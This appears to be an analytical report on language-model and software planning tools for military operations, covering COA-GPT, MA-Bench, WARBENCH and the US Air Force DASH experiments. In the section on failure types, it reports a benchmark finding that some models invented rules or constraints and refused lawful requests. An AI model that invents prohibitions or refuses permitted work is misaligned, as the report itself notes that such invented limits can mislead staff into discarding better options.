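Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to represent a military operation. The friendly force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. It gained ten points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and Goecks and Waytowich ran each plan ten times. After human feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert. However, the friendly force lost more units under COA-GPT's plans than under those of the expert or the rival AI programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was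 because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could adjust their orders throughout the battle.

The 3.4 per cent figure makes the model look better at planning than it was, because the human feedback supplied a good part of the plan. One of the two fixed feedback messages told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, and the other specified which unit should hold a particular bridge and how the rest should divide to attack the artillery. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since its units moved to set positions or flew a fixed patrol. The score had no term for civilians, supplies or law, so ignoring them did not lower a plan's score. As for the four tests in the overview, the model had to argue in writing that its plan was feasible rather than calculate whether it was.

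A plan's apparent quality depends on the enemy used to test it. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) ran simple generated plans through 50 synthetic scenarios. The friendly side won a stylised wargame 92 per cent of the time when the enemy made one randomly drawn response, and 82 per cent when the enemy drew eight and used the best. They didn't test a language model, so the percentages can't be applied to COA-GPT, but a fixed enemy like the one in StarCraft II is an easier test than either.

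### Systems that combine components

Newer designs use a language model for only part of the work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes one for South Korea. Vision models process images and video, a language model extracts tasks from the higher headquarters' order, and data-fusion software combines the results into a map of the enemy. A wargame simulation then tests several candidate plans against the enemy's most likely plan and ranks them.

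The proposed map would also include enemy units that nobody has seen. A generative model would place them where enemy doctrine and the terrain suggest they should be. They would appear in dashed lines, and observed units in solid lines. This distinction is sensible, but every later step has to preserve it. If the simulation treats both kinds of unit alike, or a language model writes "an artillery battery is behind the ridge" when nobody has seen one, the commander will mistake a guess for an observation.

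*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built and tested at Zhengzhou University in China. It divides planning among AI components called agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the platforms and a fourth checks hard constraints before the plan runs. A simulator then plays the plan against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and reacts to them. The system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The reactive opponent was also a harder test than a conventional rule-based validator, because it suppressed the planning side's units 31.8 per cent more.

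These gains seem plausible because a conventional program handles ranges and ammunition, which language models handle badly. But the group that designed the planner also designed its test, which used a single simulator. Like the optimiser, the constraint checker is limited to the rules that someone has written into it.

### Five kinds of failure

It helps to sort plan failures by what a reviewer would need in order to find them. The examples in this table are invented.

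| Failure | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | One aircraft has to be in two places at once | The list of constraints |
| Wrong fact | The plan gives a runway the wrong length | The source document |
| Assumption stated as fact | "The battery has left", where the report said "probably" | The source and its stated confidence |
| Omission | No tanker for the return flight | Independent knowledge of what the plan should contain |
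| Variants of one option | Three plans use the same route and differ only in start time | All the plans side by side |

Huang and colleagues list conflicting actions, exceeded resource limits and physically impossible manoeuvres as typical violations by a single language model working under many constraints. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning on non-military tasks, counted how often models broke a constraint again after it had been disclosed to them. Qwen3-14B, a small model, averaged about 0.8 repeat violations of the user's constraints per task. Much larger models probably do better, but an exact optimiser would have had no repeat violations.

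Legal constraints are harder, because a planner often has to recognise that one applies. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on their compliance with such constraints in military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B 79; all three developers have since released newer models. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Models that identified more of the constraints also complied more, so *WARBENCH* concludes that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. The correlation can't prove that, but it is consistent with how an optimiser fails, since a rule left out of its calculation has no effect. Unlike an optimiser, a language model may avoid a hospital without being told to, because its training text contained the rule.

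A model's training text can also lead it to state rules that don't exist. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify an action, while others refused lawful requests. An invented prohibition can lead staff to discard the option that would have harmed the fewest people, even though the error may look safe.

Planning staffs have to make assumptions, and they label them so that someone can confirm them later and prepare in case they are false. Once a draft states an assumption as a fact, nobody has a reason to do either. The Israeli intelligence reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source had much the same defect.

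A long list of generated plans may contain few worth considering. In the synthetic scenarios of Vidra and colleagues, only about two of every eight plans were non-dominated, meaning that no other plan in the set was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The dominated plans weren't necessarily copies of others, and all the plans came from random sampling, so the ratio may be quite different for a language model. The project's developers also found that their software stored the setting for the scenario's framing but never used it, so changing the setting had no effect on the plans. A staff whose planning tool had this fault could change its guidance and receive the same plans again.

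Omissions are the hardest of the five to find because there is no wrong statement to check. A reviewer who compares every statement in a plan with its source may find them all correct and still miss the missing tanker.

### MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested for omissions directly. MA stands for mission analysis, the stage of US joint planning when a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff reads the higher headquarters' order, the intelligence and the list of available forces. It then sets out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks, and what the commander still needs to know before deciding.

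Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents. The packets are deliberately incomplete and contain unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The experts also wrote 74 to 170 pass-or-fail requirements for each crisis, 1,257 in all. Of these, 1,100 describe something a good brief should contain, and 157 describe a specific mistake it should avoid. Twenty models wrote at least three briefs on each crisis, with a limit of 3,000 words, and another language model, GPT-5.6, graded them.

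The weights reflect importance. Something critically important is worth 9 points, something important 5 and a useful nuance 2. A recoverable mistake costs 5 points and a critical one 9. The score is

S = (Σ w_i over the required items that the brief contains − Σ |w_j| over the mistakes that it makes) / Σ w_i over all required items

Suppose a crisis had three required items worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake that subtracted 9. A brief that contained the first two items and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that contained all three but made the mistake would score 7/16, or about 0.44. An empty brief would score 0, and one that contained only the mistake would score below zero.

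Seven of the twenty models show the range of results:

| Model | Weighted score | All items correct | Required items present | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 59% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 55% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 53% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 56% | 52% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 49% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 41% | 36% | 5.0 |
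| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 38% | 32% | 4.5 |

The best model's score of 62 per cent includes credit for mistakes it avoided. It supplied 59 per cent of the things a brief should contain. The test used only ten crises, which leaves an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way, so it can separate the best models from the worst but can't rank models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence, including all five on one crisis, without a refusal message.

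Across the sixteen main models, briefs contained 58 per cent of the required items that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that depended on combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that the planner had to infer. The models did best at carrying over constraints (72 per cent) and the higher headquarters' mission and intent (66 per cent). They did worst at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 per cent) and at identifying decision points (38 per cent).

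Two failures in a brief by Claude Opus 5 on an operation to protect civilians in Cuba show the pattern. A table in the packet named seven partner governments and what each had offered, but the brief cited the table three times and wrote only of "willing regional partners". This is arguably minor in a short brief, though someone would have to look up the seven governments before telephoning them. The second failure is worse, because it leaves out the connection between the operation and its purpose. The brief listed the Cuban regime's vulnerabilities and called for the release of evidence of the killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

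Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the 31,882 failures on required items by searching for keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60 per cent were outright omissions, 8 per cent were incomplete and 1.6 per cent were incorrect or unsupported, while 28 per cent fitted no category. The test's design inflates the share of omissions, because each requirement tests whether the brief contains something and the usual way to fail is to leave it out. The grader was not given the packets, so it could detect a false statement only if a requirement covered it, and the 1.6 per cent therefore does not measure how often models get facts wrong.

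The 157 listed mistakes show more clearly what models wrongly assert. The average brief contained between three and five of them, depending on the model, and about two were critical. In the section on known facts, models made 44 per cent of the possible mistakes, compared with 27 per cent across all sections. Typically, a model could state as established fact that Iranian proxies were linked to events, when the intelligence summary had made that link with only moderate confidence.

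More computation did little to improve scores. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, the models' scores changed by at most 0.08 and in no consistent direction. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra used about 150 times as much reasoning text as at low effort, but scored slightly worse than at medium. Removing the word limit helped more, raising the average score by 0.098 and moving Claude Opus 5 into first place with 0.699. Previously, 27 of its 30 briefs had exceeded the limit, and the test had discarded the excess. Some omissions therefore occurred because models failed to fit the material within the limit. But without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs were three times as long, which gives staff officers more to read.

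### How far to trust the MA-Bench results

MA-Bench includes no briefs written by people, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. The lack of a human comparison is the benchmark's most serious gap. Nobody knows whether a competent staff would meet 60 or 95 per cent of the requirements, so the results can't show that models plan worse than people do.

The experts didn't agree closely on the grading either. Four qualified planners each graded the same 190 items, and their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They split two against two on 26 items. The model grader matched the majority on 78 per cent of the rest, about as well as the planners matched one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a second grader from another company, was more lenient but ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

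The count of mistakes is the least reliable result. The planners reached a majority verdict on 22 critical mistakes. Taken literally, their verdicts mean that the briefs contained 9 per cent of these mistakes, while the grader's verdicts mean 45 per cent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. They corrected thirteen items before the main test. If the planners did understand the wording, the estimate of three to five mistakes per brief is probably too high.

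Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US military and so has a commercial interest in how armed forces judge planning software. Meta, which makes the top-ranked Muse Spark, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, and Gemini's grading also put Muse Spark first. The paper's data are public, so others can repeat the grading.

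MA-Bench covers only mission analysis. Its briefs don't assign aircraft or choose weapons, so a score of 0.574 doesn't mean that 57.4% of strike plans would work. Park and colleagues argue that mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage, because errors in it lead to flawed courses of action. That seems right, but the size of the effect is unknown. A staff might notice a missing item while drafting its plans, or it might write three plans that all omit it.

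## What military exercises found about the speed, number and viability of plans

MA-Bench measured what language models leave out of a brief, but did not compare them with human staff. The US Air Force has compared software with people on a narrower task, deciding within minutes what to do about a target or some other problem. In its experiments, software wrote plans about 400 times faster than people. In one experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the human ones. These results don't measure how much better a headquarters would plan with the software.

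### The DASH series

The Air Force calls the experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They are part of the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect the networks that Air Force and Space Force commanders use. Companies and a team of military programmers have about two weeks to write a tool alongside its future users in an unclassified building in Las Vegas. Most of the users are air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations and so do much of the dynamic targeting. Each of the three events in 2025 tested one function from the Air Force's Transformational Model, which divides command and control into separate decisions.

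In DASH-1, in April 2025, the software recommended which actions towards an object, whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the battle managers worked through a combat scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. Deb Henley works in Air Force public affairs and wrote several of the official accounts.

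DASH-2, in July, was about matching weapons to targets that someone had already identified. The official account is the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the department formerly known as the Department of Defense. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave reporters a more cautious account that September, including the figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). (He has no connection with Anthropic's model of the same name.)

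DASH-3, held in September, covered whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, who gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support from tankers, reconnaissance and the aircraft that suppress air defences.

The Air Force then combined the three functions in MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH, in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports on that experiment. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (September 2026) describes another DASH held after MASH, probably the event that a government notice, copied by FedOps, had tentatively scheduled for 13 to 23 July.

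| Experiment | Task | Participants | Time | Number of options | Viability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Recommend possible actions | Four companies, one military coding team, US and Canadian battle managers | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's | Henley |
| DASH-2, General Claude's account | Match weapons to targets | Six companies, one military team, Air Force battle managers | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Some plans not completely viable | Breaking Defense |
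| DASH-2, official account | The same | The same | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many; two companies each produced over 6,000 for about 20 problems | Accuracy on par with people's; 70% in one case, which one fix would have raised to over 90% | Department of War |
| DASH-3 | Write courses of action | Six companies, one military team, US, Canadian and British operators | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | No count | 97% for the best tool, against 48% for people | Henley |
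| MASH | All three tasks in sequence | Six companies, one military team, Air Force and Space Force operators | One crew did five or six tasks in the time of one | No count | No figure | DefenseScoop |
| DASH reported in September 2026 | Complex problems in several domains | Software companies and a mixed crew under a Space Force leader | No figure | No count | No figure | Henley |

Officials described the 2025 figures as initial results, and no fuller report appears to be public. Sources also give different dates for two of the exercises. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts DASH-2 in September and DASH-3 in December, but the official photographs are dated July for DASH-2 and September for DASH-3.

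### What "400 times faster" means

Breaking Defense derived the 400-fold figure from General Claude's numbers by comparing how many plans each side produced per second. Ten plans in 8 seconds is 1.25 plans a second, and three plans in 16 minutes is one plan every 320 seconds, so the first rate is 400 times the second.

The software delivered ten plans in 8 seconds and the people delivered three in 960 seconds, so a commander would wait 120 times as long for the people's plans. The 400-fold difference is in plans per second, which also counts the software's 3.3 times as many plans (120 × 3.3 ≈ 400). The seven extra plans help only if they differ usefully from the first three and someone has time to read them.

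Ohlund gave a much lower figure for the same experiment, telling DefenseScoop that the machines had made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". General Claude's times, 16 minutes for people and 8 seconds for the software, would make the software 120 times faster, so Ohlund's figure cannot come from the same two times. It may be an average over several tools, or it may include the time a person took to use one, but neither man explained how he had measured the speeds.

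For DASH-3, Ohlund said that the software was "up to 90% faster", which most naturally means that it saved up to 90 per cent of the time. That would cut 19 minutes to 114 seconds at best. But he also said that the software wrote its plans in under a minute, which would save about 95 per cent. These two figures probably also come from different measurements.

The table converts all the claims to one scale.

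| Claim | What it compares | Reduction in time | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, "seven-fold" | Average time for a team to decide, with and without software | 7 times | 86% |
| DASH-2, "400 times" | Plans per second | 120 times | 99% |
| DASH-2, "sixteen-fold" | Time to a recommendation, by an unexplained measure | 16 times | 94% |
| DASH-3, "up to 90% faster" | Time to a course of action, by an unexplained measure | Up to 10 times | Up to 90% |

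The smallest of the four improvements, in DASH-1, is arguably the most useful because it covers the time a human-machine team took to make a decision. General Claude's 8 seconds cover only the time the software took to produce its list. However, the battle managers in DASH-1 did the scenario without software first, so they had already practised on a similar problem when they used the tools. Some of the improvement may be due to that practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

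### How many options

The figures for the number of options are also inconsistent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. General Claude said people produced three per problem, which would make the increase about a hundredfold, but the reported increase was thirtyfold. The lower figure may be an average that includes less productive tools.

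According to ExecutiveGov, the two companies' software ranked its recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. A busy battle manager given 300 ranked plans for one target will look at the top few, so the quality of those plans matters much more than the total.

In DASH-1, much of the increase in valid solutions came from responding to problems that people had not had time for. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the project, said that the software had responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, which is at most 1.5 times as many per problem. In a busy operations centre, covering more problems may be worth more than having a longer list of options for each one.

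### The errors in DASH-2

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives an example of a flawed plan, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy. Clouds can blind such a sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports the same example. The plan left out a constraint, the kind of error described in the previous section. The weapon was available and suited the target, so a reviewer who checked only those two things would have approved it.

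The software invented nothing in this example, so the error was not a hallucination (a statement that a language model makes up), despite the headline in The War Zone. Better sourcing of facts would not have prevented it.

The Department of War nevertheless reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The two accounts can both be true, because people make mistakes too, and General Claude did not say that all the human plans were viable. But "on par" is hard to interpret without the human error rate, which neither account includes. Matching people who are right 95 per cent of the time would be impressive, but if they are right half the time, as in DASH-3, half the software's plans would be unsound.

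The only percentage for DASH-2 is from a single case, in which one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If this was one of the tools that produced 6,000 solutions, which the official account does not establish, 1,800 of the solutions would have been invalid at 70 per cent and 600 at 90 per cent. "Would have" suggests that the higher figure is a projection and that nobody ran the corrected tool on new problems.

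One change could remove two-thirds of the errors, which suggests that those errors had a common cause. A developer who finds the cause can fix it once, but until then a commander who asks for more plans will mostly get more with the same fault. Human planners also share blind spots, but three officers are less likely to make the same mistake than one program is to repeat it in three plans.

The software was still faster. If only five of its ten plans had been viable, it would still have produced five sound plans in 8 seconds. Those five would have had to be identified, and General Claude expected that to require a human "for the foreseeable future". He also pointed out that the developers had had two weeks, which was too little time to build in all the checks, and that a system for real use would take longer to develop.

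### Testing the 97 per cent

The DASH-3 result looks much stronger. The best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as people's, and it wrote them in a fraction of the time. Ohlund himself explained several qualifications to the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

Seven teams took part, and the 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to cover all the human participants. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Picking out the highest score afterwards also overstates how good that tool is. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges examined 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 per cent by chance. Chance cannot explain the whole gap between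 the tools and people, because if all seven tools produced viable plans no more than 48 per cent of the time, the highest score would average only about 60 per cent.

An air force buying one tool has good reason to care about the best one. It should then retest that tool on new problems, where luck from the first test will not carry over.

People also prepared the winning tool's input. Both the human planners and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund said the winning company had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts for its software. The reported planning time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. As a hypothetical example, if two people had each spent an eight-hour day on it and the result had served 20 problems, it would have added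 48 minutes to each, more than the 19 minutes that people needed for the whole plan. The added time per problem would fall as more problems used the same data, but the company would have to repeat the work whenever the data changed.

The human participants were at a disadvantage. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants normally worked on classified networks with real performance data, but in the exercise they had to use unclassified approximations. Ohlund's team deliberately put them under time pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

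In Ohlund's defence, war produces unfamiliar problems and tired people, and the scenario was also new to the software. The trial is probably fairly good evidence that software handles a large amount of new reference data better than people do when time is short. It doesn't show how the tool would compare with experienced staff doing their regular work. SIGNAL Media quotes Ohlund describing a "great mix" of junior and senior operators, so he may be able to answer part of that question by reporting the two groups' results separately.

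The percentage of viable plans also somewhat understates the human crews' performance, because a commander needs only one good plan. If a crew writes three, as in DASH-2, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent. Real plans by one crew are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, and the commander would still have to recognise the good plan. But a staff whose plans fail half the time may still produce a workable one in most cases.

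The published DASH-3 figures also omit any score for people using the tool, although the series is named after human-machine teaming. The 97 per cent is for "machine-generated recommendations" and the 48 per cent is for people. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*) that human-machine teams would outperform either people or machines working alone. She may be right, but a team could do worse than the tool if its members rejected good plans. The laboratory may have relevant data from DASH-2, whose final demonstrations compared people alone with people using software on speed, quantity and quality.

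### How the evaluators judged viability

Henley's account of DASH-3 gives the viability percentages but not who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The closest thing to a list of criteria is Ohlund's statement that the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes in making plans. The evaluators may or may not have judged the plans on those factors.

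The choice of criteria could greatly change the result. Software that has read the spreadsheet correctly will rarely miscalculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, but deciding whether a plan serves the commander's intent requires judgment. MA-Bench's four planners agreed only moderately on requirements that experts had written in advance, and "viable and tactically valid" leaves more room for disagreement. If the DASH-3 evaluators looked mainly at ranges, timings and fuel, the 97 per cent would show that the tool calculates reliably, but would be weaker evidence that its plans were wise.

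First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. This suggests that the standard for viability was not very high, or at least that an evaluator could accept a plan as viable when its user still expected to repair it. However, she may have been using a weaker tool than the winner.

DASH-3 was also a limited test of whether the developers had fixed the best-known error in DASH-2, which weather had caused. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A closed airfield tests whether a tool can change its route, but not whether it recognizes that cloud is blocking a sensor's view. SIGNAL Media describes weather as a key focus of the experiment, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one.

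Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations. The developers had designed their tools to minimise the risk, and giving software a fixed set of data that people have checked is a well-established way to do so. However, a plan with no invented facts can still leave out something it needs, such as a tanker.

The precision of the 97 per cent figure is also unclear without the number of plans. If evaluators judged 33 plans and accepted 32, the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent. If they accepted 970 out of 1,000, it would probably lie between 96 and 98 per cent. That range would be wider if the thousand plans were variants of a few answers to 20 problems, since variants tend to succeed or fail together.

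A better test design has existed for years. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, a paper on US Army planning software, including a program called CADET, refers in its subtitle to a "Turing-test-like" validation. In such a test, evaluators grade plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. DASH could have done the same by putting all its plans into one format, having several officers grade each plan separately, and publishing how often the officers agreed.

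*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) also describes a trial at Fort Leavenworth with two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels. One team went through the Army's planning process by hand and the other used the software. The experimenters worried that such tools would make planning mechanical, but found no evidence that they did. With only one team using each method, any difference could have been due to the officers rather than the software, and finding no sign of mechanical planning is weak evidence that there was none.

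### From single functions to a workflow

According to Breaking Defense, writing the courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. Speeding up one step cannot save more time than that step took. If each step took 19 minutes, the total would be 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of it. The steps surely vary in length, and some may overlap, but making one of them "90 per cent faster" could still shorten the whole process only slightly.

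MASH was therefore a more realistic test. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes tools that worked in sequence. The first recommended actions the force could take against a target, the second ranked the capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third added any supporting forces the best matches needed. Each simulation used tools from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them.

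This arrangement lets the Air Force replace a poor tool without rebuilding the rest, but errors can accumulate along the chain. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three will be right 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, that falls to 73 per cent. A chain of 13 such steps at 97 per cent would be entirely right only 67 per cent of the time. MASH's actual results may have been better, because battle managers took part and could correct errors. They could also have been worse if a later tool handled a slightly wrong input badly.

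The Air Force has not released a viability figure for MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous successes. The only number comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, which works out to roughly 8 to 12 minutes each.

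His estimate of a five- or sixfold improvement is informal, and his team had an extra week's practice, but it describes people completing a piece of work with three linked tools. DASH-1, the other result that covers a team's decisions, showed a sevenfold improvement. Both are far below 400-fold, presumably because people still had to read, choose and coordinate. If the human part of a tasking takes 8 minutes, the whole tasking takes at least 8 minutes, however fast the software is.

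The battle managers in MASH also served as expert evaluators, testing the software's reasoning and telling the developers about its limitations. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the experiment, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the plans in the second week. Having users evaluate software while developers adjust it is a sensible way to improve it quickly, but a poor way to measure its performance. By the second week, the developers had adjusted the tools to these users and problems, and the users had invested effort in the tools. Testing with a different crew and a new scenario would provide a better measure.

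The DASH reported in September 2026 came closer to producing the necessary data. Its scenarios included mid-exercise changes to the rules of engagement, which would test whether a tool detects a new constraint. Software from the laboratory measured runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to operators and developers. Henley's article includes none of these measurements, and they may not cover the soundness of the plans, because they concern how the crew carried out the process.

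Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a similar system from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that would let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations. He found benefits and practical constraints in early experiments, and he proposes a training strategy to make AI-generated plans feasible in tactical settings. Henley, however, reported that the DASH-1 tools required minimal training. Both may be right, because learning to operate a tool is much easier than learning to recognize when its plan is wrong.

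### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The XVIII Airborne Corps reported that, with Maven, 20 people did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. This figure measures staff numbers, so it cannot be compared with the DASH results for planning speed. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same period, the human time available per target fell by a factor of 100, for example from an hour to 36 seconds.

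Software may have done the work of the other 59 minutes and 24 seconds, and done it well. Much of the work in 2003 was moving information between systems, which computers can do without any loss of judgment, but some of it was analysis, and the comparison does not separate the two. It also leaves out others whose work the 20 people relied on, such as the contractors who label Maven's training images and the analysts elsewhere who supply intelligence, and a targeting cell can shrink because its tasks have moved elsewhere, without any reduction in total labour.

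Networks, satellite imagery and digital maps also improved in the nearly two decades between the two figures, so Maven was not the only change. A headquarters with 2022's networks and no AI would surely have needed fewer than 2,000 people, though there is no good way to estimate how many fewer.

This is a weaker measurement than DASH-1, in which battle managers faced similar scenarios with and without the software. But it comes from a working headquarters that had used its system for two years, while the DASH tools were two weeks old. The corps could measure Maven's contribution by giving two comparable staffs the same intelligence and the same amount of time, with Maven available to only one. It would then count each staff's correct and incorrect nominations and all the labour involved, including labour outside the room.

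## What it costs to check an AI-generated plan

The software in DASH-2 generated its ten plans in eight seconds, but someone then had to check which were viable. The Air Force does not appear to have published how long that took. The model below shows how much depends on this checking. Its percentages are illustrative, including those that match a DASH result, because no published result shows how well people checked the plans.

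### How many unsound plans get through

Write p for the share of plans that are viable and c for the catch rate, the share of unsound plans that the checker rejects. Assume for now that the checker never rejects a viable plan. It then approves all the viable plans, which are a share p of the total, and also the unsound plans it misses, which are a share (1 − p)(1 − c). So

unsound share of approved plans = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p]

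If 70 plans out of 100 are viable and the checker catches half of the other 30, it approves 85 plans. Fifteen of those, or about 18 per cent, are not viable.

| Viable plans (p) | No check | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 52% | 35% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 97% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A good tool with a mediocre reviewer does better here than a mediocre tool with a good reviewer. To bring the 70 per cent tool's error rate after review down to 1.5 per cent, a reviewer would have to catch about 96 per cent of its unsound plans. An air force might therefore do better to spend money on improving the software than on hiring reviewers, provided that the 97 per cent figure holds up outside an exercise.

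However, p and c are linked. Developers usually fix the obvious errors first, and reviewers would have caught most of those anyway. Suppose a reviewer catches 27 of the 30 unsound plans, and the developer then fixes the errors in 20 of those 27. Viability rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but the reviewer still misses the same three plans. The catch rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent with no change in the reviewer's skill, and the unsound share of approved plans falls only from 4 to 3 per cent. Breaking Defense described the errors in DASH-2 as subtle, so they were already the kind that are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

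Real checkers also reject some viable plans. If the checker with the 90 per cent catch rate also rejected a fifth of the 70 viable plans, it would approve 56 viable plans and three unsound ones. The unsound share of approved plans would barely change, at 5 per cent, but the staff would have lost 14 viable plans.

### Break-even time

In DASH-2, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software wrote ten in eight seconds. If one person checks all ten in turn and spends more than about 95 seconds on each, using the software takes longer than having people write the three plans themselves.

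This assumes that the manual plans need no separate check because the planners checked them while writing. That assumption favors the human planners, since fewer than half of the human plans in DASH-3 were viable. If each of the three manual plans needed the same check as the software's plans, the break-even point would rise to 136 seconds. A reviewer who read only three of the software's ten plans would have more than five minutes for each.

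In 95 seconds, a reviewer can read a short plan and compare its timings, but probably can't find out what kind of sensor a weapon has, look up the forecast and realise that cloud will blind it. Ten reviewers working in parallel could each take almost 16 minutes, but they would use up to two and a half hours of staff time to save a few minutes.

A commander who needs only one plan can stop at the first viable one. If each plan has the same independent chance p of being viable, and the check is always right, this takes 1/p checks on average, or about 1.4 when p is 70 per cent and just over one when it is 97 per cent. At 70 per cent, the break-even time rises to about 11 minutes per check, so using the software is still faster with a fairly careful review.

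The average holds only if the plans fail independently, but plans from one program tend to share faults. In the extreme case, all ten plans are viable 70 per cent of the time and none is viable the other 30 per cent, so checking more of them never helps. Stopping at the first viable plan also means the commander may not get the best one. If the checker misses half of the unsound plans, the first plan it approves still has an 18 per cent chance of being unsound.

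Assigning and scheduling aircraft for the daily air tasking order now takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a schedule in minutes, and review and revision to bring the total to perhaps a few hours. The system does not exist yet, but if their projection is right, the staff would save most of the hours now spent, even after checking the schedule, and nearly all of the remaining time would be human work.

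### Reviewing a target list

A force that intends to strike every target on a list must check every entry. If it gets a thousand nominations a day and each takes 30 minutes to check, the work comes to 500 hours a day. That requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

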